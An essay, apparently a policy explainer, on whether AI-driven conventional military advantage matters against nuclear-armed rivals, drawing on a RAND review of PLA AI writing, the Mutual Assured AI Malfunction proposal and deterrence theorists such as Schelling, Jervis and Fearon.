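China's leader, Xi Jinping, wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to be a world-class force by mid-century. He calls the last stage of its modernisation "intelligentization". For the RAND report *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 to find out what this means in practice. They searched 16 journals in which PLA researchers publish, as well as military newspapers, television reports and officers' statements.

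Most of the research aimed to improve kill chains. Chinese researchers were working on software to spot small targets, identify radars, track ships, guide missiles and predict what an approaching drone would do. Two authors from an air defence brigade described an "order-dispatch" system. Commanders would publish a list of targets, and the software would assign each one to the most suitable weapon, much as a taxi app matches passengers with drivers. Maven already helps American officers do something similar.

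Chinese military writers also hope to use AI in logistics, which would help with the resupply problems that limit faster targeting. PLA units reported using it to manage their warehouses. Some researchers wanted to send humanoid robots to the front with 3D printers to make spare parts, but admitted that the robots' power supply, movement and software weren't good enough yet.

Many of the articles openly discussed the PLA's weaknesses. Its researchers lack realistic data, especially on underwater operations and complex air combat. The PLA also worries that its officers don't understand AI well enough to use it. This adds to an older complaint about the "five incapables", meaning officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy their forces or deal with surprises. AI might help such officers, but it could also mislead them. Chinese writers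 warned about backdoors, fake signals from the enemy, and "information cocoons", in which commanders overlook whatever their software doesn't show them.

Wang and colleagues found many reports of the PLA using AI in logistics and training. But they found no evidence that it had used AI to speed up decisions or help autonomous weapons work together, only conceptual discussion of these uses in PLA publications. Chinese state television made the most impressive claim, reporting in January 2026 that one operator had controlled more than 200 drones in tests.

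This is weak evidence that China has no such systems, since an army has good reason to keep its best weapons secret. The RAND researchers also relied on abstracts when they couldn't get the full articles, and couldn't tell which articles had influenced the PLA. They noticed that PLA authors wrote little about escalation or losing control of AI, but couldn't say whether the PLA was neglecting these subjects or discussing them in secret. The review is better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has. Its sample also ends seven months before the United States used Maven in Iran.

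### How leads erode

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Few countries can copy an expensive innovation. If it also requires a lot of reorganisation, the first country to adopt it properly may keep its advantage for longer, because rivals that can afford the equipment may still be unable to use it well.

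Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1942 the American and Japanese navies were much better at carrier warfare. Britain launched the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. It was expensive too, but other navies could use such ships much as they had used their older ones, and Germany had a similar ship in service by 1909. The new design also reduced Britain's existing lead by making its many older battleships less valuable.

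Training a leading AI model is very expensive, but running a copy costs much less, and civilian customers pay for much of the development. On Horowitz's theory, the software should spread quickly, and the country that reorganises its forces best should keep its advantage longest.

Some developers speed up the spread of AI capabilities by publishing open models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, using different measures, it had put the gap at about a year. Both estimates cover only released models, so they leave out any better models that companies keep for their own use.

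A country three months behind in AI models could be years behind in weapons, or hardly behind at all. Even with equally good AI, an army may be ten years behind if it has no suitable factories, sensors or trained staff. It may also lack the secret data, such as recordings of enemy radars, that would make a general-purpose model useful in battle. But if two countries have similar factories and both take five years to build a new missile, being three months behind in AI may hardly matter.

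Espionage can suddenly close the gap between two countries' models. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage would make any AI advantage short-lived. A country that copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the whole model. When Soviet spies obtained American atomic secrets in the 1940s, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, and it tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. A country that stole an AGI could start using it much sooner, but would need chips to run it. With a fifth of the leader's computing power, it could run a fifth as many copies.

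Rivals can also look for countermeasures instead of copying the leader. In Ukraine, drones controlled through a thin optical fibre got past jammers that had stopped far more expensive drones. The leader's AI might find an answer to each countermeasure, but the leader would then have to produce that answer and get it to the troops.

Vaynman and Volpe expect leads to be too short to exploit, and think countries won't take big risks because they will be too unsure how large their leads are. They largely assume this rather than prove it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a country whose AI improved itself fast enough might keep its lead for years or even indefinitely.

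The disagreement is partly about whether to measure a lead in calendar time or in research progress. If the leader's AI research became ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of progress at the old rate. But if the follower got the same speed-up seven months later, the leader would have only seven months to use its advantage. That is long enough to launch a cyberattack, but probably not to build a new air force. To keep its lead for longer, the leader would have to improve even faster or stop the follower from catching up.

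### What would rivals do during a temporary lead?

A country fights a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Hendrycks and colleagues note that early in the nuclear age the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so governments don't always strike when they see a rival catching up.

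A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let

- V be the value that a country places on its present security;
- p be the probability that it expects to lose that security if its rival's AI project succeeds;
- q be the probability that an attack would stop the project;
- c be the cost of the attack, including any retaliation.

If the country waits, it expects to lose pV. An attack would prevent a fraction q of that loss, so attacking looks worthwhile if

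qpV > c, or p > c / (qV).

Suppose V is 100 and the country would lose 40 in an open war. If an attack is sure to stop the project, the country will attack if it thinks p is above 40 percent. If the attack has only an even chance of working, p has to be above 80 percent. With covert sabotage, the country might lose only 4, so even if sabotage works only half the time, it looks worthwhile whenever p is above 8 percent. A worried rival is therefore much more likely to try sabotage than to start a war, though the victim might respond by starting one.

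Whether a government attacks depends on how powerful it believes AGI is, and Mueller says these beliefs matter more than the facts. Even if Fearon is right that AGI can't overcome a nuclear deterrent, a government that disagrees might attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. But he admits that the American government has less influence over these beliefs than AI companies, which have strong incentives to exaggerate because doing so attracts investment.

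Foreign governments may not distinguish a company's capabilities from its government's. Patell and Guest cite a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The Chinese researchers consistently treated the company's work as a sign of American state power.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons against it. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia have a reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project succeeds. Those countries might hope that a limited attack would not lead to nuclear war.

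Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racing country to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not realise what was at stake, but the case for racing assumes that they do. The country might hide the project, but superintelligence would probably require too many chips and too much electricity for that. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would have to be close, and the country might lose. Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments would be better off agreeing not to race, if each could verify that the others were complying.

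This argument works best if superintelligence produces a sudden leap. If military AI improves gradually, rivals have less reason to attack because they can probably keep up, but the leader also has less reason to race.

Governments may find it hard to tell which of these situations they are in. In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period may be the one before AGI, when countries know little about each other's progress. She thinks a faster and more open race could therefore be safer. Openness would help if a nervous government learned that its rival was not close to a decisive advantage, but if it learned that the rival was a month away, p would rise and an attack would become more likely.

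### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If any country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. Since every country would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues claim the major powers are already in this situation, whether or not those powers recognise it.

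A rival could begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally it could fire missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a country could protect itself by putting its data centres underground, because construction would take three to five times as long, the whole project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

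They want governments to tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses, to build data centres far from cities, and to accept inspections. They think the standoff would give countries time to agree on how to develop more powerful AI safely, and don't expect it to last for decades.

One objection is that a country may not know when to act. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a data centre training a superintelligence may look much like one running a chatbot. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI inspectors could examine the code on site and report only whether the project was allowed. Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about inspecting AI, because its military and civilian uses look almost identical and inspectors would need access to commercial and military secrets. If governments can't tell the projects apart, they may attack a harmless one or miss a dangerous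 one.

Sabotage might also fail. American AI work is spread across several companies and many sites, and Mueller doubts it would be easy to make all of that work vulnerable enough to reassure China, even if the government and the companies agreed to try. Destroying one data centre might delay the project by a few months, and attackers would have trouble destroying every copy of a finished model.

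Secrecy is also a problem. The proposal favors covert attacks because they leave few signs and would cause little diplomatic trouble. But training runs sometimes fail without any sabotage, so the victim may blame bad luck and try again. It may also blame the wrong country and retaliate against it. Threats are less likely to deter sabotage if governments can't be sure who attacked them.

The leading country may find it hard to deter sabotage even if it can identify the attacker, because threatening to destroy the attacker's data centres in return may not be enough. Mueller compares this to chess, where a losing player might gladly give up a rook to take a queen. The leading country would have to threaten something the attacker valued more, which would make a wider war more likely.

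MAIM is meant to prevent a sudden bid for total dominance, so it would also do little to stop a conventional advantage that grew gradually. Slightly better drones, faster targeting and more efficient factories every year might never seem alarming enough to justify an attack, but after ten years they could give one country clear conventional superiority. Rivals would have to respond by building their own weapons and finding countermeasures.

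A leader could also try to make rivals less afraid of what it would do with its advantage. Patell and Guest discuss how the United States might promise not to threaten other countries' survival and make that promise believable. One difficulty is that a penalty for breaking the promise might look severe today but trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. Another is that a later president might have different aims. Still, the promise only has to lower p enough to make an attack look like a bad choice, and if rivals expect to catch up, it only has to last until they do.

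A rival's confidence in its nuclear weapons could have the same effect. If Chinese leaders believed that their missiles would still deter an invasion after the United States had AGI, they might worry about losing influence or losing a war over Taiwan, but they would have much less reason to fear for China's survival. Starting a preventive war with another nuclear power would then be far more dangerous for them than getting AGI second.

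## How does a conventional advantage differ from a nuclear deterrent?

A country that lost the race to AGI could still rely on its nuclear missiles, because they don't have to win a battle to be useful. The economist Thomas Schelling explains why in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), which distinguishes military strength from the power to hurt. A country uses military strength when it takes a hill or sinks a fleet, and the power to hurt when it makes people suffer, or threatens to, until they give it what it wants.

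For most of history, an army had to win before it could do much harm to the enemy's people. Greeks and Romans who captured a city often killed the men and enslaved the women and children, but the losers couldn't do the same to them. In the First World War, the German army couldn't reach most French civilians without breaking through the Allied lines. By 1944 German V-2 rockets could fly over the armies and hit London, but Schelling points out that they lacked a payload worth carrying, which nuclear warheads later provided.

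Nuclear weapons let a country exterminate another's population in hours, even while losing the war. Schelling thinks this is what changed, rather than the amount of destruction possible. By August 1945 Japan was defenceless, and he argues that the United States could probably have exterminated its population without nuclear weapons, given enough time and persistence.

### The nuclear revolution

In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie concluded that the main purpose of the armed forces, which had been to win wars, must now be to avert them. The Modern War Institute at West Point quotes him in an article about superintelligence and deterrence.

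The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea into a theory in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), which several scholars reassessed 30 years later in a *Book Review Roundtable* introduced by Gavin. According to the theory, when two countries both have a second-strike capability, neither can win an all-out war, because the loser can still destroy the winner's society. Jervis expected such countries to stay at peace, have few crises and avoid pressing their advantages too far. He also expected political outcomes to depend little on either the nuclear or the conventional balance. If he is right, a country that used AGI to multiply its conventional strength might barely improve its position against a nuclear rival.

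Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), judges whether a country has won a war by whether it ends up better off than if it had given in. Britain and France ended the Second World War worse off than they began it, but better off than if they had submitted to the Nazis, so it made sense to fight. An all-out nuclear war would leave a country worse off than if it had made the concessions its enemy demanded.

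In a conventional war, at least one side can hope to come out ahead. The political scientist John Mueller thought that modern conventional war was already terrible enough to keep the great powers at peace. He wrote that a jump from the 50th floor is more frightening than one from the fifth, but that hardly anyone who enjoys life would try either. Jervis replied that most people in Germany and Japan survived their defeat in World War II, that many later prospered, and that the war did not destroy the Allies.

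### Relative strength and absolute damage

Conventional strength depends on what the other side has. In the earlier naval example, ten ships destroyed an enemy fleet when each enemy ship could stop three missiles, but did no damage when each could stop four. Schelling observes that opposing strengths may cancel each other but pain doesn't. If two countries can each destroy the other's cities, a country's missiles make its own people safer only if they can destroy the other's missiles or deter their use.

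A country with 20 warheads that are sure to get through can hit 20 targets whether its enemy has 100 warheads or 5,000. Enemy drones don't change this, however many there are, unless they can find the warheads or stop them. Charles Glaser, a contributor to Gavin's roundtable, estimates that destroying between tens and a few hundred targets would essentially bring down a society. If a country needs 100 warheads for this and has 1,000, an attacker has to stop more than 90 percent of them, or more than 95 percent if the country builds another 1,000.

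Schelling allows for an important exception. Two gunfighters can each kill the other, but the faster one may leave the slower one unable to shoot back. Similarly, if one country could destroy the other's nuclear weapons before they were launched, the weapons would encourage an attack instead of deterring it. The Lowy Institute has published an argument that AGI would give its first owner so great an advantage that mutual assured destruction would no longer apply. This would be true if AGI let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before launch, but better conventional forces alone wouldn't be enough.

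### North Korea

Fearon's main example, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, is North Korea. It has less than half the population of South Korea, about a fourteenth that of the United States and about a fiftieth that of China, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. He argues that before nuclear weapons existed, a country like this would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion.

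The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but Fearon says this doesn't make an invasion more feasible if enough North Korean weapons would survive to retaliate. American superiority hasn't persuaded Kim Jong Un to stop building nuclear weapons. Fearon applies the same reasoning to economic growth. A country used to need a large economy to pay for the forces that kept invaders out. If AGI made the American economy ten times larger, the United States could spend far more on its military, but North Korean missiles could still destroy the same cities.

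North Korea is not a clear-cut example of nuclear deterrence, because its government survived for more than half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006. It had an alliance with China and enough artillery near the border to do terrible damage to Seoul, which Fearon notes is dangerously exposed even to a conventional attack. Iraq had no such ally in 2003 and could not threaten a comparable target, and the United States overthrew its government within weeks.

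But nuclear weapons could protect Kim's government if its other protections failed. China might abandon it, or an enemy with excellent sensors and huge numbers of drones might destroy most of the artillery before it could do much damage. A few nuclear missiles could still make an invasion too dangerous, although a small arsenal is easier to destroy than a large one. Glaser warns that Jervis's theory was about countries that could destroy each other's societies, and may not apply when the two sides are so unequal. He thinks the United States might be able to use its greater ability to inflict harm as leverage over a small nuclear state, though this would be very risky without a perfect defense.

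### The wrestling match and the auction

Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. A stronger wrestler can beat a more determined opponent, but an auction goes to the highest bidder, regardless of strength. Nuclear powers bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by doing limited nuclear damage, and a country can keep bidding after its army has lost. So how much each side cares about what is at stake matters at least as much as the balance of conventional forces.

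A simple model shows how this works. Let V be the value of the prize to a country, D the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, and p the probability that holding out leads to one. If the country holds out and its opponent backs down, it gets V. If it gives in, it gets nothing. Holding out is worthwhile as long as

(1 − p)V − pD > 0, or p < V / (V + D).

Suppose a government values its own survival at 50, an invader values overthrowing it at 5, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war.

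| Country | Value of the prize (V) | Nuclear damage (D) | Highest risk it will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Invader | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Invader, with half the damage | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Invader, with a tenth of the damage | 5 | 10 | 33% |

The invader will accept a risk of up to about 5 percent before giving up, while the defender will accept up to 33 percent. The calculation doesn't include the size of the invader's army. Better tanks and drones would make no difference unless they changed V or D, for example by destroying some of the defender's missiles. Even halving the damage wouldn't help the invader much, because it would have to cut the damage by 90 percent before it would accept as much risk as the defender.

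A real government wouldn't know how much risk its opponent would accept. Each might keep raising the risk because it expected the other to give in, and both would suffer if war came. The invader could also have the advantage if it cared more about the prize. In a dispute over a distant island, for example, the country with the weaker claim might care more about the island.

The Berlin crisis of 1961 had some features of this kind of auction. West Berlin was about 100 miles inside East Germany, and the Western allies couldn't hold it with conventional forces against a determined attack. In a memo to President Kennedy that July, Schelling argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons, the purpose should be to convince Soviet leaders that the risk was rising, and destroying the target would be incidental. Kennedy's national security adviser wrote that the memo made a "deep impression"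 on the president.

Gavin identifies a serious problem with this advice, which is that Soviet leaders might have mistaken a limited strike for the start of a general war and launched their missiles before they lost them. In the end neither side used nuclear weapons, and the threat of nuclear war kept West Berlin, which the allied armies could not protect, in Western hands.

### What each can credibly threaten

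Berlin was unusual because nuclear threats are generally hard to believe when a country's survival is not at stake. Schelling's chapter *The Art of Commitment* contrasts Churchill's promise to fight on the beaches, which nobody imagined he had to deliberate over, with Britain's declaration of war on Germany over Poland, a choice it might have made differently. Schelling adds that many territories are not worth a war, especially one that might escalate beyond control.

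Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons and Argentina had none. Few people would have believed a British threat to destroy Buenos Aires over islands with about 1,800 inhabitants. Britain sent a fleet and recaptured the islands within three months. Conventional forces are useful in such disputes because a government can use as much force as the stakes justify.

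A nuclear threat can still deter an attacker who isn't sure it is a bluff. A 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 is on average as bad as the certainty of losing 10. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, therefore thinks America's nuclear arsenal may do much to discourage a large attack on its AI infrastructure. But he expects the risk of nuclear retaliation to be close to zero below some level of sabotage, and neither side may know that level in advance. To deter smaller attacks, a country needs smaller punishments that it would be willing to carry out.

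Unlike nuclear weapons, conventional forces can also escort ships, enforce a blockade or keep an invader off an ally's beaches without destroying what they are protecting. A country that led in AGI might become much better at all of these, even if it never dared to invade another nuclear power.

Conventional strength has limits too. Schelling remarks that by force alone "we cannot even lead a horse to water"; we can only drag it there. In the American campaign against Iran, for example, sinking Iran's navy didn't reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

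### Deterrence by denial

A conventional advantage can also deter a war by making an invasion likely to fail. When the stakes are small, the threat to fight back conventionally is more credible than a nuclear threat, because the defender would want to stop the invasion anyway.

Mueller points out two weaknesses in deterrence by denial. The defender has to pay for its defences in advance, whereas it pays to carry out a threat only if the threat fails to deter. Denial also depends on the attack being expensive, because an attacker that can try for almost nothing may as well do so even when it will probably fail. An amphibious invasion is expensive enough, but a cyberattack might not be.

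Conventional deterrence has a poor record. John Mearsheimer's *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) argues that it usually holds when a potential attacker expects a long war of attrition, and is likely to fail when the attacker thinks it can win quickly. One of his main cases is the German attack on France in 1940. Hitler wanted to attack in autumn 1939, but many of his generals resisted because the plan offered no prospect of a decisive victory. Early in 1940 Germany adopted a better plan, which sent its tanks through the Ardennes forest. It attacked in May and won even though the Allies had more tanks. France signed an armistice six weeks after the attack began.

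A country with superior AI might therefore fail to deter a rival that thinks it has found a way around that superiority. A planning system that could produce a workable plan for doing so, or just one the rival believed would work, could weaken conventional deterrence even if neither side acquired new weapons.

Jervis thinks nuclear deterrence is stronger than conventional deterrence partly because nuclear war could bring total destruction so quickly that a government can't count on having time to change its mind. In a conventional war, a government can try for a quick victory and negotiate if its losses become too high. It may be wrong about how easily it can stop, as European governments were in 1914, but the possibility of stopping makes starting a war less frightening.

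Governments also disagree about who would win a conventional war. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 to each, and a war would do 20 in damage to each. If both think they have a 75 percent chance of winning, each expects to gain 55 by fighting. No division of the prize can satisfy both, because they would need 110 in total. If both thought their chances were even, each would expect to gain only 30, and they could find a compromise. But if a nuclear war would do 1,000 in damage to each, neither would choose it even if it were certain to get the prize.

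An advantage in AI may be particularly easy to dispute. Satellites can count an enemy's ships, but they can't measure how well its software picks targets. The owner could demonstrate the software, but this would give rivals a chance to look for countermeasures. Even the American advantage in 1991, which came from visible equipment, was hard to appreciate beforehand. The best forecasters expected far more coalition casualties than occurred, so Saddam Hussein's misjudgment isn't surprising.

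AGI might make such misjudgements less common. In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggests that it could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. Fearon doubts that governments could tell whether AGI's forecasts of a war were better, because they have no comparable wars to test them on. Two countries might also get different forecasts from different systems.

The historical comparison with nuclear deterrence isn't entirely fair to conventional deterrence, which has had centuries to fail and whose successes are easy to overlook. Nuclear deterrence has existed only since the 1940s, among a handful of countries, and it hasn't prevented every attack. Soviet and Chinese troops skirmished on their border in 1969. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when many people already believed it had nuclear weapons, and Jervis notes that Syria nearly pushed the Israelis off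 the Golan Heights. Israel's major conventional victory six years earlier hadn't deterred that attack either.

### Did the nuclear revolution happen?

If Jervis's theory is correct, countries with secure nuclear forces should have had little reason to compete for military advantage. Nina Tannenwald, another contributor to Gavin's roundtable, says the theory implies small arsenals, modest conventional forces and no missile defences. Instead, the United States and the Soviet Union each deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads. The United States aimed many of its warheads at Soviet nuclear forces, and in 2002 it abandoned the treaty that limited missile defences. Nuclear powers also kept buying tanks, ships and aircraft, as if warheads alone could not protect them.

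In *The Revolution that Failed*, the subject of Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable*, Brendan Green uses American documents from 1969 to 1979 to argue that American leaders never fully believed in a permanent nuclear stalemate. They worried that small technical changes could make their missiles, submarines or bombers vulnerable. They also worried that Soviet leaders thought they could survive a nuclear war. Intelligence analysts estimated in 1975 that the Soviets probably expected their shelters to protect enough officials and managers for the country to continue as a nation.

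Albert Wohlstetter made a similar argument in the late 1950s in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He warned that deterrence isn't automatic when both sides have nuclear weapons, because the weapons also have to survive an attack. A review of Green's book in War on the Rocks concludes that policymakers understood this problem better than most of the scholars who told them the arms race was unnecessary.

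Green may give political leaders too much credit for directing the competition. Scott Sagan, writing in Mahnken's roundtable, describes an American policy adopted in 1974 that was supposed to spare Soviet cities in a limited nuclear war. Military planners defined "city" so that their attack would have destroyed those cities anyway, and civilian officials discovered this only in the 1980s. Some of the competition may therefore have come from military organisations following their own preferences, whatever political leaders believed about the nuclear balance.

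Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that new technology is making nuclear forces easier to destroy, so governments will keep trying to escape the stalemate. But Glaser quotes their conclusion that countries with considerable resources can still protect their forces, "albeit with considerable cost and effort".

Jervis's explanation was that leaders still thought about nuclear weapons as they had thought about conventional ones. Some wanted superiority only because they believed the other side took it seriously. This helps to defend his claim that nobody could win a nuclear war, but it also makes his theory a poor guide to what governments will do. If a country with AGI thinks it can escape mutual vulnerability, it may spend heavily on trying, and its rivals will probably build more weapons in response, even if the attempt is unlikely to succeed.

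The theory predicts wars better than it predicts spending. The superpowers never fought each other directly during the Cold War, and no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Tannenwald quotes Joshua Rovner's observation that leaders wouldn't take the same risks with nuclear weapons as with conventional forces. Green's evidence doesn't contradict this. American leaders worried that their nuclear forces might not survive an attack, but his documents don't show them believing that a better army would let them conquer the Soviet Union.

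Glaser defends most of the theory, but he thinks Jervis may have gone too far in dismissing the conventional balance. Jervis argued that as long as a war might escalate, the ability to defeat an invasion with conventional forces is neither necessary nor very helpful. Glaser thinks such a defence, and sometimes even conventional superiority, could be more useful than Jervis claimed. A government that can stop an invasion without nuclear weapons doesn't have to choose between losing territory and raising the risk of nuclear war.

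## Can a conventionally superior state win against a nuclear-armed one?

Whether a country has won a war depends on what it was fighting for. A country that captures a province has won if it wanted the province, but not if it wanted the enemy to close its nuclear plants. Most wars have at least one of four aims: conquering a country or replacing its government, taking a limited piece of territory, defending an ally, and coercion, which means hurting or threatening an opponent until it gives in.

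*Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (Center for Global Security Research, 2026), which came out of a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, treats victory as shaping the opponent's choices and political will. By that standard, even a brilliant campaign is incomplete until the opponent decides to stop fighting.

### Against a state without nuclear weapons

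A much stronger army can usually conquer a country that has no nuclear weapons, but controlling it afterwards is harder. The Taliban lost Kabul five weeks after American air strikes on Afghanistan began on 7 October 2001, but retook it in August 2021. The political scientist Alex Weisiger, writing for Perry World House, says that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military capacity.

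An occupation needs people more than firepower. The American military's 2006 counterinsurgency manual recommended about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. Iraq had roughly 25 million people in 2003, so it would have needed about 500,000 soldiers and police by that standard, but only about 150,000 American troops were there that summer. Better targeting wouldn't have made up the difference, because people still had to guard power stations, run checkpoints and keep neighbours from killing each other.

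AGI might help with some of this. Robots could patrol roads while software translated conversations and matched faces. An occupier willing to watch everyone and punish whole families might need far fewer soldiers than the Americans did. But Weisiger thinks AGI could harden resistance, because people who suspect that all friendly messages are machine-made propaganda may stop believing them. Nobody has occupied a whole country with such tools, so it is hard to know which effect would be larger.

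A limited piece of territory is easier to hold, especially if the people who might resist have left. When Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, more than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the whole population, fled within days. Defending an ally is easier still, since the inhabitants want the help and a local government can take over. Kuwait's emir returned about two weeks after the coalition's victory in 1991.

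Coercion has a mixed record. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days until Serbia withdrew its forces from Kosovo, though Serbia's leaders also had reason to fear a ground invasion and could no longer count on Russia. The bombing of Iran in 2026 did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz. NATO demanded one province from Serbia, while the United States wanted Iran to give up things its leaders saw as protection against the next attack.

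### Against a state that has them

No country has conquered a nuclear-armed state. Weisiger expects nuclear weapons to rule out direct challenges to such a state's core interests even if its opponent has AGI. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* describes a stronger view, associated with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, that small conventional forces are as good as large ones because nobody can use the large ones against a nuclear power.

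Whether nuclear weapons can deter a conventionally superior state also depends on what the two sides are fighting over. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten America's existence. They also doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They conclude that if the United States lost the race to AGI, it would lose the power to police the world but could still defend its own territory.

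A conventional advantage can therefore help a state take or hold territory that its nuclear-armed opponent can accept losing. It can also protect an ally, because an attacker that can't win conventionally must either back down or use nuclear weapons. It is much less useful for coercing an opponent over vital interests, because the opponent can keep bidding in Fearon's nuclear auction. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon adds that AGI might provide new ways to hurt another country's population from a distance, but nuclear powers can already do that to each other.

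### The stability-instability paradox

In 1954 the British writer B. H. Liddell Hart suggested that the hydrogen bomb would make full-scale war less likely but limited war more likely, through "widespread local aggression". In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described what strategists now call the stability-instability paradox, in which a more stable nuclear balance makes the balance at lower levels of violence less stable.

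Suppose two countries both have a second-strike capability, and each knows that neither wants to start a nuclear war. One of them might then seize a disputed valley, confident that its opponent won't destroy both countries over it. If both sides keep the war small, the side with better conventional forces in the area should win. On this reasoning, the nuclear stalemate makes superior drones and targeting more valuable, at least in limited territorial disputes.

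Arms Control Wonk's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (2010), by the nuclear expert Michael Krepon, notes that people who cite Snyder, including Krepon, usually overlook Snyder's caveat that "one could argue precisely the opposite". If neither side fears a disarming strike, a losing country might use one or two nuclear weapons without expecting an all-out response. The risk of such gradual escalation could discourage anyone from seizing the valley.

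Krepon doubts that the nuclear balance ever felt very stable, because Washington and Moscow saw greater dangers as their competition intensified. But he accepts that nuclear weapons made the superpowers wary of fighting each other directly, while still allowing proxy wars and provocations.

NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, lists the rivalries in which people think the paradox applies or soon will: NATO and Russia, the United States and China, the US–South Korean alliance and North Korea, and India and Pakistan. Park's *Nuclear Opportunism* extends the paradox to wars in which one side has no nuclear weapons but its supporters do. Park argues that the nuclear balance between Russia and Ukraine's backers limits how far the war can escalate, but that a long and brutal conventional war can continue below that limit.

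Better evidence would come from comparing many disputes. Bowen's *The Logic of Escalation and the Benefit of Conventional Military Preponderance* outlines a study of crises between nuclear powers that compares each side's troops, tanks, aircraft, ships and submarines in the disputed area. Bowen theorizes that a country bargains better if it can win several kinds of conventional fight, from a blockade to a large land battle, because it can raise the stakes gradually, while an opponent with fewer options must soon either back down or take a risk that the prize doesn't justify.

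Bowen expects a conventional advantage to help most in disputes over peripheral interests. When vital interests are at stake, nuclear threats are more credible and conventional options matter less. A country might therefore spend most of its military budget on an advantage that is most useful in the disputes it cares about least. Bowen's outline describes work in progress, and he admits that some cases fit his theory poorly. The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s fit it, but in Berlin the United States kept its position despite having fewer conventional options than the Soviet Union.

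Such comparisons can also mislead because weak countries avoid some crises. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* finds that having more nuclear weapons is associated with winning crises when two countries' arsenals are similar in size, but gives no advantage when the arsenals are very unequal. Its explanation is that a country with a tiny arsenal gives in before a crisis starts unless giving in would threaten its existence, so the crises that do occur involve unusually determined opponents. Similarly, if AGI gave a country overwhelming conventional strength, many of its successes might never show up as crises, and the opponents who still resisted might be those with the most to lose.

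### Threats to use nuclear weapons first

A country that expects to lose a conventional war can threaten to use nuclear weapons first. NATO did this for most of the Cold War because it doubted that its armies could stop a full Soviet attack. In 1967 it adopted "flexible response", a strategy of fighting conventionally for as long as it could and using nuclear weapons if it was losing. By then the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe.

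These weapons might have destroyed the countries they were supposed to protect. In Carte Blanche, a 1955 NATO air exercise, umpires estimated that the simulated nuclear strikes would have killed about 1.7 million Germans. Schelling thought, as he had in his advice on Berlin, that the weapons were meant to raise the risk of a wider war and didn't have to be able to win one.

Pakistan is in a similar position today, with a much smaller army and economy than India's. In an interview published in 2002, General Khalid Kidwai, who then ran its nuclear planning staff, said that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy, or pushed it into political collapse. India's army developed plans for quick, shallow attacks that would stop short of these thresholds. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr,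 a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, which it could use against Indian tanks soon after they crossed the border.

After the Cold War, Russia adopted NATO's earlier policy of relying on nuclear weapons to offset a weaker conventional force. The Soviet Union had promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first, when its army in Europe was larger than NATO's. Russia dropped that promise in 1993, when its army was deteriorating badly. Until November 2024, its published policy allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state. It then lowered the threshold to a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity.

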